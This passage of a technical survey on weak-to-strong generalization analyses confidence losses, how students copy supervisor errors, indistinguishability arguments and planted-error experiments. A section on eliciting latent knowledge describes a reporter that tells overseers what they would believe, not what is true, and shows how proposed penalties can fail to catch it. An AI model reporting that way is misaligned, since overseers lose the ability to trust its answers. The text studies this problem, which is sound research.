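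However, the other terms also change. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.8 and the student moves from 0.8 to 0.95. The student's entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and the reverse cross-entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.29. The difference between them, KL(student, supervisor), rises from 0 to 0.09. If yes is correct, the student's loss falls from 0.22 to 0.05. If no is correct, the loss rises from 1.61 to 3.00, and the residual must be at least 1.48 for the inequality to hold.

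Greater confidence can thus increase both the apparent gain and the residual. The inequality applies to a student trained with the actual confidence loss, but it guarantees improvement only if the residual stays small, which the paper has not shown for cross-entropy.

### When most of a group starts wrong

The influence of related examples on one another has no built-in preference for the truth. Consider ten related inputs whose correct answer is yes, and suppose that training moves the student's log-odds on all ten by the same amount. It starts at 0.4 on seven of them and 0.6 on the other three, and the hard weak labels agree with its answers. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the student settles here:

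| | Seven inputs that start wrong | Three inputs that start right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After plain training | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| After training with α = 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The seven wrong labels lower the shared log-odds more than the three right ones raise them. Plain training already turns the three right answers wrong, but leaves them close to the boundary. With the confidence loss, their rounded answer changes to no as soon as they cross the boundary, and their target drops from 1 to 0.25. The loss then pushes the student further from their weak labels, even though those labels are correct. If seven of the ten had started right, the same arithmetic would have corrected the other three and brought them to 0.88.

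Consistency produces the same reversal. Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs in one class are wrongly labeled, and any answer a student gives throughout the correctly labeled part spreads to 90% of the wrongly labeled part, and vice versa. A consistent student that follows the 400 correct labels disagrees with 540 wrong ones, while one that follows the 600 wrong labels disagrees with only 360 correct ones. The second student fits the weak labels better but gets only 40 inputs right, compared with the supervisor's 400. Lang and colleagues exclude this case by requiring α to be below one half, and Wei and colleagues by requiring an error rate below a third.

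Such a requirement can hold for a class as a whole but fail within part of it. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 inputs form one well-connected group, in which 18 labels are wrong, and the other 100 form a separate group, in which 80 are wrong. The supervisor's error on the class is 9.8%. Expansion is below 0.19, because the correct labels in the large group reach only 18 of the 98 mistakes. A student that gives every input in a group that group's majority label corrects those 18 mistakes but loses the 20 right answers in the small group. Its error is 10%, close to the supervisor's, but it gets every input in the small group wrong. Copyable errors are likely to produce groups like the small one, because the feature that misled the supervisor on those inputs can also make them look alike to the student.

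## What no method can decide from weak labels alone

Every guarantee so far requires that the student's head can express the truth, that the truth lies along strong directions, or that most related inputs start with the right answer. A developer with only weak labels cannot check these conditions, because the same training data can be consistent with two different truths.

### Two worlds with the same data

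Suppose the task is to judge 1,000 customer-service replies, and the student's representation has one direction that tracks whether a reply is accurate and another that tracks whether it is polite. In world A, the developer wants accurate replies, and politeness sometimes causes the supervisor to mislabel replies. In world B, the developer wants polite replies, and accuracy sometimes causes the errors. The inputs, the weak labels and the pretrained student are the same in both worlds.

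Suppose directions A and B give the same answer on 600 replies and opposite answers on 400. The supervisor gives the shared answer on 500 of the 600, and it agrees with A on 200 of the 400 and with B on the other 200. It is therefore right on 700 of the 1,000 replies whichever direction gives the correct answers, so knowing its accuracy would not help to tell which one does.

A training method that sees only these data returns the same student in both. (If it uses random numbers, it returns each possible student with the same probability in both.)

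| Student | Correct in world A | Correct in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every weak label | 700 | 700 |
| Follows direction A | 1,000 | 600 |
| Follows direction B | 600 | 1,000 |
| Gives the shared answer where there is one, otherwise copies | 800 | 800 |

The student that follows A corrects 300 errors and introduces none in world A, but corrects 100 and introduces 200 in world B. Any student is right about each of the 400 disputed replies in exactly one of the two worlds, so every method gets an average of 200 of them right across the two worlds. A better method can help in both worlds only on the other 600 replies, where the supervisor made 100 mistakes that contradict both directions.

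The defenses against copying break the tie using something other than the truth. A confidence loss preserves whichever direction the student's answers followed when α became large. Early stopping favors the direction the student learns faster, and a restricted head favors the one it can express. If pretraining has made accuracy more prominent than politeness, all three defenses may do well in world A and badly in world B. Expansion does not solve this problem, since it depends on which labels are wrong and may hold in only one of the worlds.

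The argument does not apply to a method that uses true labels anywhere, for example to choose the stopping point. True labels can also influence a method's design, which is less visible. Burns and colleagues scored their students against true labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets.

### The formal result and the cost of settling it

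*Accuracy Is Not Value* turns this argument into a theorem about squared error. Let g be the supervisor's answer, s the student's and f the truth. The student's gain is the supervisor's error minus its own. When both squares are expanded, f² cancels, which leaves

gain = average of g² − average of s² − 2 × average of f(g − s)

Unlabeled inputs are enough to compute the first two averages. Only the third involves the truth, and no amount of unlabeled data supplies it.

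The paper's example has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student's head can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The true answer is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
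| Strong ceiling's error | 1 | 1 |

The paper's term for trusted labels is "anchors", meaning randomly drawn inputs with their true answers, possibly with added noise that averages to zero at every input. Without anchors, a procedure for judging whether the student improves on its supervisor receives the same data in both worlds, so it answers "yes" with the same probability q in both. It is wrong with probability q in the first world, where the student does not improve, and 1 − q in the second, where it does. The larger of these is at least 1/2, so in the worst case no such procedure does better than a coin toss, even with unlimited unlabeled data and any number of trial students.

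The supervisor in this example does worse than a model that always answers zero, which would have an error of only 1.25. A second example in the paper uses a supervisor that beats this baseline. The truth is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other, and the supervisor has only the feature u, which it has fitted to the truth as well as possible. Its error is 5 in both worlds, compared with 6 for always answering zero. A student whose only feature is proportional to u − v + 2z has an error of about 4.83 in the first world and 7.5 in the second. The strong ceiling's error is the same in both worlds, so knowing it and the supervisor's error would still not be enough to tell whether the student improves on the supervisor.

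The theorem assumes squared error and a student that learns by a linear rule: training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. This holds for linear and ridge heads on frozen representations, and for gradient descent on such a head from zero weights with a preset stopping time. It generally doesn't hold for full fine-tuning, and it doesn't hold for the confidence loss, which involves rounding, a nonlinear step. The theorem's figures therefore don't apply to those two methods, although the two-worlds argument still does.

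The examples also depend on the student being unable to express part of the truth. They therefore don't conflict with the misfit inequality, which assumes that the student can express the whole truth. Weak labels cannot confirm that assumption.

Even under that assumption, the developer may not know which supervisor to use. Suppose a second supervisor answers −2u + z − v, and the truth is either ½u or −½u. The best student learns from a mixture that puts 5/8 of the weight on the first supervisor if the truth is ½u, and 3/8 if it is −½u. Comparing the supervisors' answers shows how their errors differ, but it cannot reveal an error they share.

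With anchors, the developer can estimate the missing average directly. In the paper's simplest case, the anchors have noise of standard deviation σ and the gain is either γ or −γ. The paper's estimator needs about 10.8 × σ²/γ² anchors to get the sign right 95% of the time. If γ is a tenth of σ, that is about 1,080 anchors, and any procedure would need at least about 320. Halving γ quadruples both numbers.

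The formula also suggests that trusted labels are most useful where student and supervisor disagree. Where they give the same answer, g − s is zero and the truth doesn't affect the gain. Agreements don't affect the gain on yes-or-no tasks either. In the earlier 1,000-item example, the student with 820 correct answers is right on 75% of its disagreements with the supervisor, while the student with 620 is right on 25%. Twenty trusted labels on randomly chosen disagreements would usually tell these students apart, since the second student would be right on ten or more only about 1.4% of the time.

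### What the size of the disagreement allows

The developer needs no trusted labels to measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor. The disagreement rate limits how far their accuracies can differ, because each disagreement changes the number of correct answers by at most one. A student that disagrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 16% of items must have an accuracy between 54% and 86%. The student with 620 correct answers, or 62% accuracy, is one example.

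Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar bound for classification. With error measured as KL divergence from the truth,

|student error − supervisor error| ≤ C √KL(supervisor, student)

where C is a positive constant. They also bounded the difference in calibration error. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answer is yes on 70% of the inputs to which it gives a 70% probability of yes. For two possible answers, take the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency as the calibration error. Their result then becomes

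|student calibration error − supervisor calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(supervisor, student)))

Under these bounds, a student that almost copies its supervisor cannot improve on it by much. The bounds allow a large improvement by a student that departs from its supervisor, but they do not guarantee any, because the supervisor's own error lies in the middle of the range they permit for the student's error. In the two-worlds example, the student that follows A is equally far from its supervisor whether it gains 300 correct answers or loses 100.

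The calibration bound is also loose. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows the calibration errors to differ by about 0.10, and a divergence of 0.1 allows about 0.31. By comparison, the smallest models in Yao and colleagues' experiments had calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.05 after training on true labels. A confidence loss moves the student away from the supervisor's probabilities, so the bound is unlikely to limit such a student's calibration error much.

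Those experiments used pairs of chatbot replies, and the models had to pick the one people preferred for harmlessness. With more training epochs, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards those of their supervisors, so imitation made the students less accurate but better calibrated. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the weak labels. Copying alone cannot explain it, though, since a perfect copy would have matched the supervisor.

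### The human simulator

In the customer-service example, the student might learn the wrong one of two features. A capable student could also learn to simulate the supervisor, as described earlier. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built an alignment problem around this second possibility, with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond.

One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. A second part, the reporter, answers people's questions using the predictor's internal state. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the video keeps showing the diamond. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. Someone then asks the reporter whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could translate what the predictor represents into an answer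 and say no, in which case Christiano and colleagues call it a direct translator. It could also infer what a person watching the forecast video would conclude and say yes, in which case they call it a human simulator.

If people label only situations they understand, their conclusions are true, so a reporter that tells the truth and one that simulates a person's conclusions both fit the training labels perfectly. The two give different answers later, in situations that people cannot judge. The problem therefore arises even when every label is right, and any wrong labels favor the simulator. The model may represent the truth in either case, but the weak labels do not determine whether it reports the truth.

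Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would favor the direct translator, and found a counterexample to each. One proposal penalizes the reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation, much as a restricted head might read only from an early layer. This would favor the translator if the simulator needed the finished video, while the translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed what happens to the diamond. But the predictor can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Once the screen is in place, people will think the diamond is safe, whether or not the thief goes on to take it.

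Another proposal penalizes answers that are inconsistent across related situations. A simulator could still pass by learning what looks consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight and think some consistency check might make honest answers much easier to compute. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a reward for answers that are harder to predict. A reporter could earn it by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video. These counterexamples show that these methods can fail, but they don't establish how often that would happen.

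Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy is certain to produce an honest AI system if it depends only on the system's behavior, even when all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy may instead produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would rate as true. In their example, a system answers questions about weather reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so developers cannot directly check its answers about sunshine.

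The result applies to strategies that treat equally capable systems alike. It does not cover strategies that use the model's internal states or that make some capable systems more likely than others. Most of the defenses against copying are meant to do the second. They could work in practice, but only if they tend to favor the truth.

### What could support trust in pretraining

There is good reason to expect that they might, because the theorems are about the worst case and the two worlds need not be equally likely. As described earlier, pretraining may have made the truth easier to learn than the supervisor's quirks. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. This advantage for the truth is an assumption about the student's prior, meaning the rules it favors before seeing any labels.

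Enough weak labels can outweigh a prior that favors the truth. For a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, one hypothesis is that its labels are the truth with random errors, so the truth predicts 70% of them. Another is that its errors are systematic, and a rule that simulates the supervisor predicts 95% of its labels. If the second hypothesis is correct, each label multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.5 on average, so about 34 labels would cancel a prior of a million to one against it.

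An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore soon copy a predictable supervisor. A real student has to find a rule that simulates the supervisor by gradient descent, which may be slow, and its head may be unable to represent that rule. Early stopping and restricted heads can be seen as ways to keep the labels from outweighing the prior, which helps only if the prior favors the truth.

The truth-direction experiments described earlier are one kind of evidence that models represent the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites another kind, research finding that models could estimate whether their own answers were correct and that these estimates improved with scale. These findings show that the student has knowledge to elicit, but not that training on weak labels will elicit it.

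Methods that use no task labels test the prior more directly, because what they find has to come from the model and the inputs. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods by having Llama-3.1-8B judge political statements that differed in both factual accuracy and political leaning. The prompt specified which to classify. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. On mathematics problems, the methods got worse when one of the two proposed solutions, chosen at random, came with a note that a character agreed with it.

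These results show that good benchmark results are weak evidence for a favorable prior, because the usual datasets often contain no feature more prominent than the truth. We can't conclude that models generally favor something other than the truth, since Canavan and colleagues built these datasets to be difficult, and the same kinds of methods do well on many standard benchmarks.

Some tasks are not in the model's prior. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial task of choosing the better of two poems, where the better one always mentioned the sun and the other did not. Without labels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than random guessing. Weak labels could have taught it the rule. But a developer's real preference for poems about the sun and a supervisor's accidental bias towards them would look the same in the labels, so a defense that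 filtered out the bias would also filter out the preference.

The prior may also be less favorable in future models. Burns and colleagues warn of pretraining leakage. Their student models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which had already exposed them to human-level answers on tasks like those tested. Superhuman knowledge may not appear in the training text in that form, which could make it harder to elicit.

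A small set of trusted labels could test the assumption for a particular student and task if it includes inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. Easy inputs don't help much, since a direct translator and a human simulator both answer them correctly. Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this by combining unsupervised methods with true labels from a much easier task, in which the model compares the sizes of numbers. This sometimes worked better than either approach alone but did not reliably solve the problem.

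The trusted labels must also be free of the supervisor's bias. *Accuracy Is Not Value* notes that if they contain a systematic error of their own, they can identify only the truth plus that error, no matter how many labels are collected. When the supervisor is human, getting unbiased labels might mean paying experts to check a few hard answers at length, or waiting to see how a prediction turns out. Random sampling can also miss the inputs that matter. If an error that the student can copy affects only a distinct 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen trusted labels will cover none of those inputs about 37% of the time.

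## Experiments with planted supervisor errors

An experimenter who knows the true answers and chooses which labels to make wrong can tell a supervisor's bias from the task itself, which a developer with only weak labels cannot do. If two sets of labels are equally accurate but produce very different students, the difference must come from which examples are mislabeled. Burns and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind in the weak-to-strong setting.

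### Removing the noise but keeping the pattern

The simplest test used SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and a frozen representation from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The supervisor and student were both linear heads on this representation, but the supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features a weight of zero. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 examples with true labels, and its student then trained on the supervisor's hard labels for another 13,000 examples.

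Students barely improved on these supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared many of their errors. Agreement fell short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on the weights. The small gain is consistent with the misfit inequality, since these students could express their supervisor's whole function.

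For comparison, the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

This comparison does not completely isolate copying. A supervisor with few features probably makes most of its mistakes on questions that are hard to judge from the representation, whereas random flips fall on easy and hard questions alike. A student that reads the same representation may get some of those hard questions wrong without copying the supervisor.

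In a third test, the researchers combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features reached about the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. It had filtered out the noise but barely improved on the supervisor's own mistakes.

A student can get a good PGR without correcting any of the supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time and we then flip a random fifth of its labels, which leaves 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them correct. A student that copies the original supervisor perfectly gets 80%. If the strong ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR with the noisy labels as the baseline is (80 − 68)/(90 − 68) = 12/22, or about 0.55.

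### Six supervisors with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues next compared six sets of labels on each of several language datasets, all with the same error rate. One came from an ordinary weak model. For the other five, they started from the true labels and flipped:

- random examples
- the longest prompts, counted in characters
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
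- the examples that the strong ceiling model got right with the most confidence

PGR varied wildly between these sets, and so did the effect of the training method.

A small calculation shows how much the placement of errors can matter. Suppose the student's representation has a single truth direction, x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the correct answer is yes whenever x is positive. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let the student fit one weight to x. Under either squared error or cross-entropy, that weight takes the sign of the average of label × x. With 30% of the labels wrong, the average depends on where they fall:

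| Which 30% of the labels are wrong | Average of label × x | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Those closest to x = 0 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Random ones | 0.32 | 100% |
| Those of the longest prompts, if length is unrelated to x | 0.32 | 100% |
| Those farthest from x = 0 | −0.13 | 0% |

Errors on the clearest examples do the most harm because those examples have the most influence on the fit. In this toy case, flipping the labels on the clearest 24% is enough to reverse what the student learns, even though the other 76% are correct. A more flexible student could instead learn the actual pattern of the labels, including the errors, and end up at 70% accuracy.

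The length pattern is harmless here only because the student is so restricted. To copy it, a student must compute the right answer, detect that the prompt is long and give the opposite answer. A weighted sum of truth and length cannot do this, but a fully trained network can learn to combine them, and a frozen representation may already contain the combination. A restricted head is therefore a promising defense against this error, though Burns and colleagues did not report testing it.

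*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a regression example of the same effect. The supervisors have an average squared error of 5, and the student's error is 3 or 6, depending on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' errors.

Which examples are mislabeled also affects how training progresses. Burns and colleagues tracked how often students agreed with their supervisors during training on three datasets. Students trained on a weak model's labels often improved at first, then got worse as they started to learn its errors. The confidence loss reduced this decline. Students picked up the errors much faster when the longest prompts were mislabeled, but often kept improving throughout training when labels were flipped at random.

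Early stopping can therefore help with the weak model's errors, but the useful window is much shorter for the length errors, and stopping early often serves no purpose for random flips. The confidence loss can also act too late, because it cannot protect a correct answer from a contradicting hard label until α is above 0.5. If the student has learned the length rule by then, the loss preserves the copied mistake. Burns and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the confidence loss can help even with errors that are easy to imitate.

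Most of these planted errors contradict what a good student would answer. Real supervisors also make mistakes on examples that the student gets wrong on its own. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of vision-language models that train on their own synthetic examples, measures this overlap directly, on the grounds that errors concentrated on a model's existing failures reinforce them. The confidence loss doesn't protect against such errors, because both of its terms push the student towards the wrong answer.

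### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

Changing which labels are wrong also changes the content of the labels. In a last test, Burns and colleagues kept the weak labels fixed and changed only how easy they were to copy. They added to every prompt a sentence in which a speaker gives the weak model's answer as an opinion (such as "I think this is correct") and asks what the student thinks. The student could then match its supervisor by reading one word in that sentence.

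| Average PGR | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

This is the most direct evidence that the gains on ordinary tasks depend on copying being difficult. The student had the same pretraining and the same weak labels in both columns, and it could still have solved the task from the rest of the prompt. The experiment lacks a control with a random stated opinion, which would show whether the extra sentence hurts the student in some other way. But with plain training, PGR is so close to 0 that simple copying is by far the most likely explanation.

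The spread of ± 0.108 is more than twice the average of 0.046, and the researchers do not say what it measures. If the spread is the standard deviation across tasks, few tasks probably have a PGR near the average. For example, 19 tasks with a PGR of 0 and three with a PGR of 1/3 would give an average of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the spread is the standard error of the average, the average is less than half a standard error from zero, and the test provides no real evidence that the confidence loss helps in general. The researchers report a substantial gain on several tasks, which fits a standard deviation across tasks better.

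We would expect this split from the two resting points. On tasks where the student has already learned to reproduce the supervisor's answer by the time α is large, the loss makes it more confident in that answer. On tasks where the student answers correctly from the start, some of its correct answers may survive until the loss protects them. This explanation is untested. If it is right, the tasks with a gain should be those on which the pretrained model was already accurate without further training.

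The prompt test is deliberately extreme, because real test questions don't come with the supervisor's opinion attached. Burns and colleagues used it to represent future models that are very good at predicting people. Such a model would have to infer the supervisor's likely answer from the question, which is harder than reading it in the prompt but perhaps not much harder than answering correctly. They also suggest that regularization may matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well. That suggestion remains open, because the confidence loss was the only defense they compared with plain training in these planted tests.

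### Misleading groups in the training data

An experimenter can plant the cause of the errors and let the supervisor make them, instead of flipping labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* does this with image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually matches the answer. In the training set of Waterbirds, 3,498 of 4,795 images show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. The rest, the minority group, are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that uses only the background would be right on 95% of these images, but on only half of a test set with equal numbers of each combination.

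The study varies two quantities: the minority group's share of the supervisor's labeled data, a, and its share of the student's weakly labeled data, b. In its theory, both models are linear regressions that can express the truth, and the supervisor errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Take the case in which the student represents group membership in a completely different way from the supervisor and has unlimited weak labels. On a test set split evenly between the groups, the errors are then proportional to

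supervisor: k + (0.5 − a)² · D

student: 1 + (b − a)² · D

Here k is one more than the number of dimensions in which the supervisor represents the group, and D measures how far apart the two groups lie in that representation. With k = 2 and D = 20, the formulas give:

| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
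| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

In the second row, the student does worse than its supervisor because it cannot represent errors that depend on the group and instead averages them over its own data. More weak labels would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited number. A regression is most reliable near the center of the data it was fitted to, so the supervisor's errors average out best if the student is trained on the same mix of groups as the supervisor.

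If instead the student represents the groups exactly as the supervisor does, b drops out of the formula and the two errors are equal. The student then copies the supervisor completely, as the SciQ students nearly did.

The theory covers a mild form of the problem, in which the supervisor would learn the task perfectly if it had unlimited labels, however rare the minority group was. A supervisor that cannot tell a bird from its background would keep making the same mistakes even with unlimited labels.

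The experiments used linear classification heads on five frozen image models, combined these into ten supervisor-student pairs, and tested each pair on four datasets. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of the 40 pair-dataset combinations. When the supervisor was trained on the original unbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced the gain in 32 of the 40. The supervisor and test set stayed the same, so the smaller gain means that the student itself became less accurate on a balanced test after training on balanced inputs.

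That result makes sense given the supervisor's labels, though it would surprise anyone who balances data to remove bias. A supervisor that relies on the background mislabels mainly images from the minority group, so adding more of those images gives the student more wrong labels, all of which support the background rule.

### Retraining on confident examples

The same study proposes a remedy that needs no information about the groups. After ordinary training on weak labels, it selects the examples on which the student is most confident and retrains the student on their weak labels with a noise-robust loss called generalized cross-entropy:

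(1 − P^q) / q

P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A higher q weakens the pull of labels that the student finds implausible. If the student gives a weak label a probability of 0.1, ordinary cross-entropy pulls on its log-odds with a strength of 0.90, and the robust loss with q = 0.7 pulls with a strength of only 0.18. Unlike the confidence loss, it never pushes the student away from the label, so on an isolated example it delays copying without preventing it. (Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from this loss on their ordinary tasks.)

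Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, the study also tested the confidence loss. It reports how much retraining improved on plain training, and how far it was ahead of the confidence loss. Subtracting one from the other gives the confidence loss's own improvement:

| Supervisor's data | Student's data | Measure | Retraining | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
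| Balanced | 5% minority | Average accuracy | +6.3% | +1.1% |
| Balanced | 5% minority | Worst-group accuracy | +10.1% | +6.2% |
| 5% minority | Balanced | Average accuracy | +7.7% | +1.8% |
| 5% minority | Balanced | Worst-group accuracy | +32.2% | +28.7% |

These are relative improvements averaged over model pairs, so a rise from 20% to 30% correct counts as 50%, and pairs that started with low accuracy can dominate the average. Retraining did best in every row. But with a biased supervisor, the confidence loss achieved nearly nine tenths of retraining's improvement on the worst group, where a defense against copying matters most.

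Some of retraining's lead may also come from tuning. The researchers tried 14 combinations of settings for retraining in the first case and nine in the second, but only four values of α for the confidence loss. The only validation set they describe is a fifth of the balanced, correctly labeled test data. If they used it to choose the settings, both methods were tuned with correct labels that a developer with only weak labels would not have.

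With a biased supervisor and balanced student data, the examples the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and supervisor and student were both nearly always right about them. Retraining on these examples thus worked largely by leaving out the minority images, along with most of the wrong labels. The selected examples do not support the interpretation that a confident student can detect its supervisor's mistakes. In the same setting, removing the selection lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.8 points, and replacing the robust loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1.0.

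On the remaining images, the bird and the background nearly always indicate the same answer, so the labels give the student almost no reason to prefer one over the other. This is close to the two-worlds situation described earlier. These students presumably came to rely more on the bird because pretraining had made birds easy to recognize. The researchers chose datasets close to the models' pretraining data partly for this reason. If the background were more prominent to a student, selecting confident examples could discard the images that might have corrected it.

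### How often real errors resemble planted ones

Experiments with planted errors can show that a certain kind of mistake causes a student to copy, but not how often real supervisors make that kind of mistake. The student's accuracy depends heavily on that frequency. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs, and the student removes all of its random errors and copies all of its systematic ones. The student is right 95% of the time if systematic errors account for 5 of those 30 percentage points, but only 75% of the time if they account for 25.

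Simple rules for planting errors also leave out features of real ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) took its bad labels from neural networks that imitated human ratings of online comments. It argues that such networks share traits with human raters that simpler synthetic errors lack, such as making more mistakes on harder examples. Flipping the labels of the longest prompts does not reproduce that pattern. An experiment can reproduce it by flipping labels where the ceiling model is least confident, but low confidence shows what is hard for the student's own model family, which may differ from what is hard for a person.

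A more direct approach is to measure the overlap in unaltered data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 12 pairs of supervisors and untrained students on 15 ordinary language tasks to test whether their similarity before training predicts the gain from training with the confidence loss. This comparison needs true labels but no planted errors, and researchers could repeat it with human supervisors.

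## Benchmark tests of confidence losses

On ordinary benchmarks, the supervisor's errors are whatever a small model happens to get wrong. They include random slips, errors the student can learn to copy, and errors on questions the student would also miss. The auxiliary confidence loss has had one major success on these benchmarks, but later tests with other models have found smaller and less consistent effects.

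### The original result

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on 22 language datasets, on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment. They converted each dataset into a yes-or-no task with roughly balanced classes. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The researchers trained the students on soft labels and used accuracy on held-out weak labels to choose when to stop, so the plain baseline already included a form of early stopping.

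With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student came close to its strong ceiling. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it.

The loss did little or lowered accuracy on some tasks, which the median does not show. Burns and colleagues give two examples of when this happened, a small gap between supervisor and student and a dataset on which larger models do worse even when they train on true labels. The second is easy to understand, because the student's own answers on that dataset are poor ones to preserve. For confidentiality, the plots identify the datasets only by number, so outsiders cannot check what the tasks where the loss failed have in common.

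Overtuning probably does not explain the success, because the researchers held out the largest model and 14 of the datasets from tuning. They also acknowledged the method's limits. Their best result on chess puzzles came from a chain of intermediate models, and their best on reward modeling came from extra pretraining on the task's text.

The variants of the loss were tested only in preliminary experiments. The squared-distance and entropy terms helped when only the student's linear head was trained, but generally did worse than the main loss when the whole model was trained. The product loss beat plain training on two datasets but fell well short of the main loss.

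### Which shared answers disappeared

The confidence loss substantially lowered student-supervisor agreement. Lower agreement can be good or bad, as the counting identity shows, so Burns and colleagues measured agreement separately on items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong. Most of the drop was on items the supervisor got wrong.

Some invented numbers show why the split matters. Suppose a supervisor is right on 600 of 1,000 items and the strong ceiling on 900. These two students have the PGRs of the headline result:

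| | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, supervisor right (600 items) | 540 | 530 |
| Same answer, supervisor wrong (400 items) | 265 | 90 |
| Total agreement | 805 | 620 |
| Correct answers | 675 | 840 |
| PGR | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The second student agrees with its supervisor on 185 fewer items than the first, and on 175 of those it corrects a supervisor error. If the 185 disagreements had been spread evenly over the items on which the first student and its supervisor agreed, the second student would have lost about 124 correct answers and gained 61, and its total would have dropped to 612.

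In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On a yes-or-no task this has an exact meaning. Items on which both models are right count towards both figures, so the comparison comes down to the supervisor's errors:

student accuracy − agreement = supervisor errors corrected − supervisor errors shared

When a student's agreement with its supervisor is lower than its accuracy, the student has therefore corrected more than half of the supervisor's errors. The second student in the table corrected 310 errors and repeated 90.

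Larger students also shared fewer of their supervisors' errors under plain training, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence loss thus worked best on students that already tended to disagree with their supervisors when the supervisors were wrong.

### A test with smaller open models

EleutherAI repeated the comparison with Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (eight billion) as the student. It used 25 datasets, including all those in the original study, and dropped the four on which every model was nearly perfect. The confidence loss had a weight α of 0.5.

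The loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets. A one-sided t-test of whether the average change is above zero gave p = 0.135. A one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size, gave p = 0.079. EleutherAI concludes that the evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset is weak.

The count of improved datasets looks more convincing than either test. If the loss made no difference, 16 or more of the 21 datasets would improve only about 1.3% of the time. The Wilcoxon result is weaker because the five declines were fairly large. Its p-value implies an average rank of about 15 for the declines and 10 for the improvements, where 21 is the largest change. So the loss seems to have helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few. A method that preserves the student's answers whether they are right or wrong could easily produce that pattern.

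The two studies also used different metrics. EleutherAI scored its models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen yes item above a randomly chosen no item. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the student's predictions. If part of the original gain came from moving predictions to the correct side of 0.5, as the class-balancing threshold might do, that part would appear in accuracy but not in ROC AUC.

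Neither the entropy penalty nor the confidence-window loss, which skips examples on which the student is already confident, did better than cross-entropy. The entropy result is unsurprising if α was also 0.5 in that test, because at that weight the penalty does little to preserve the student's disagreements with its supervisor.
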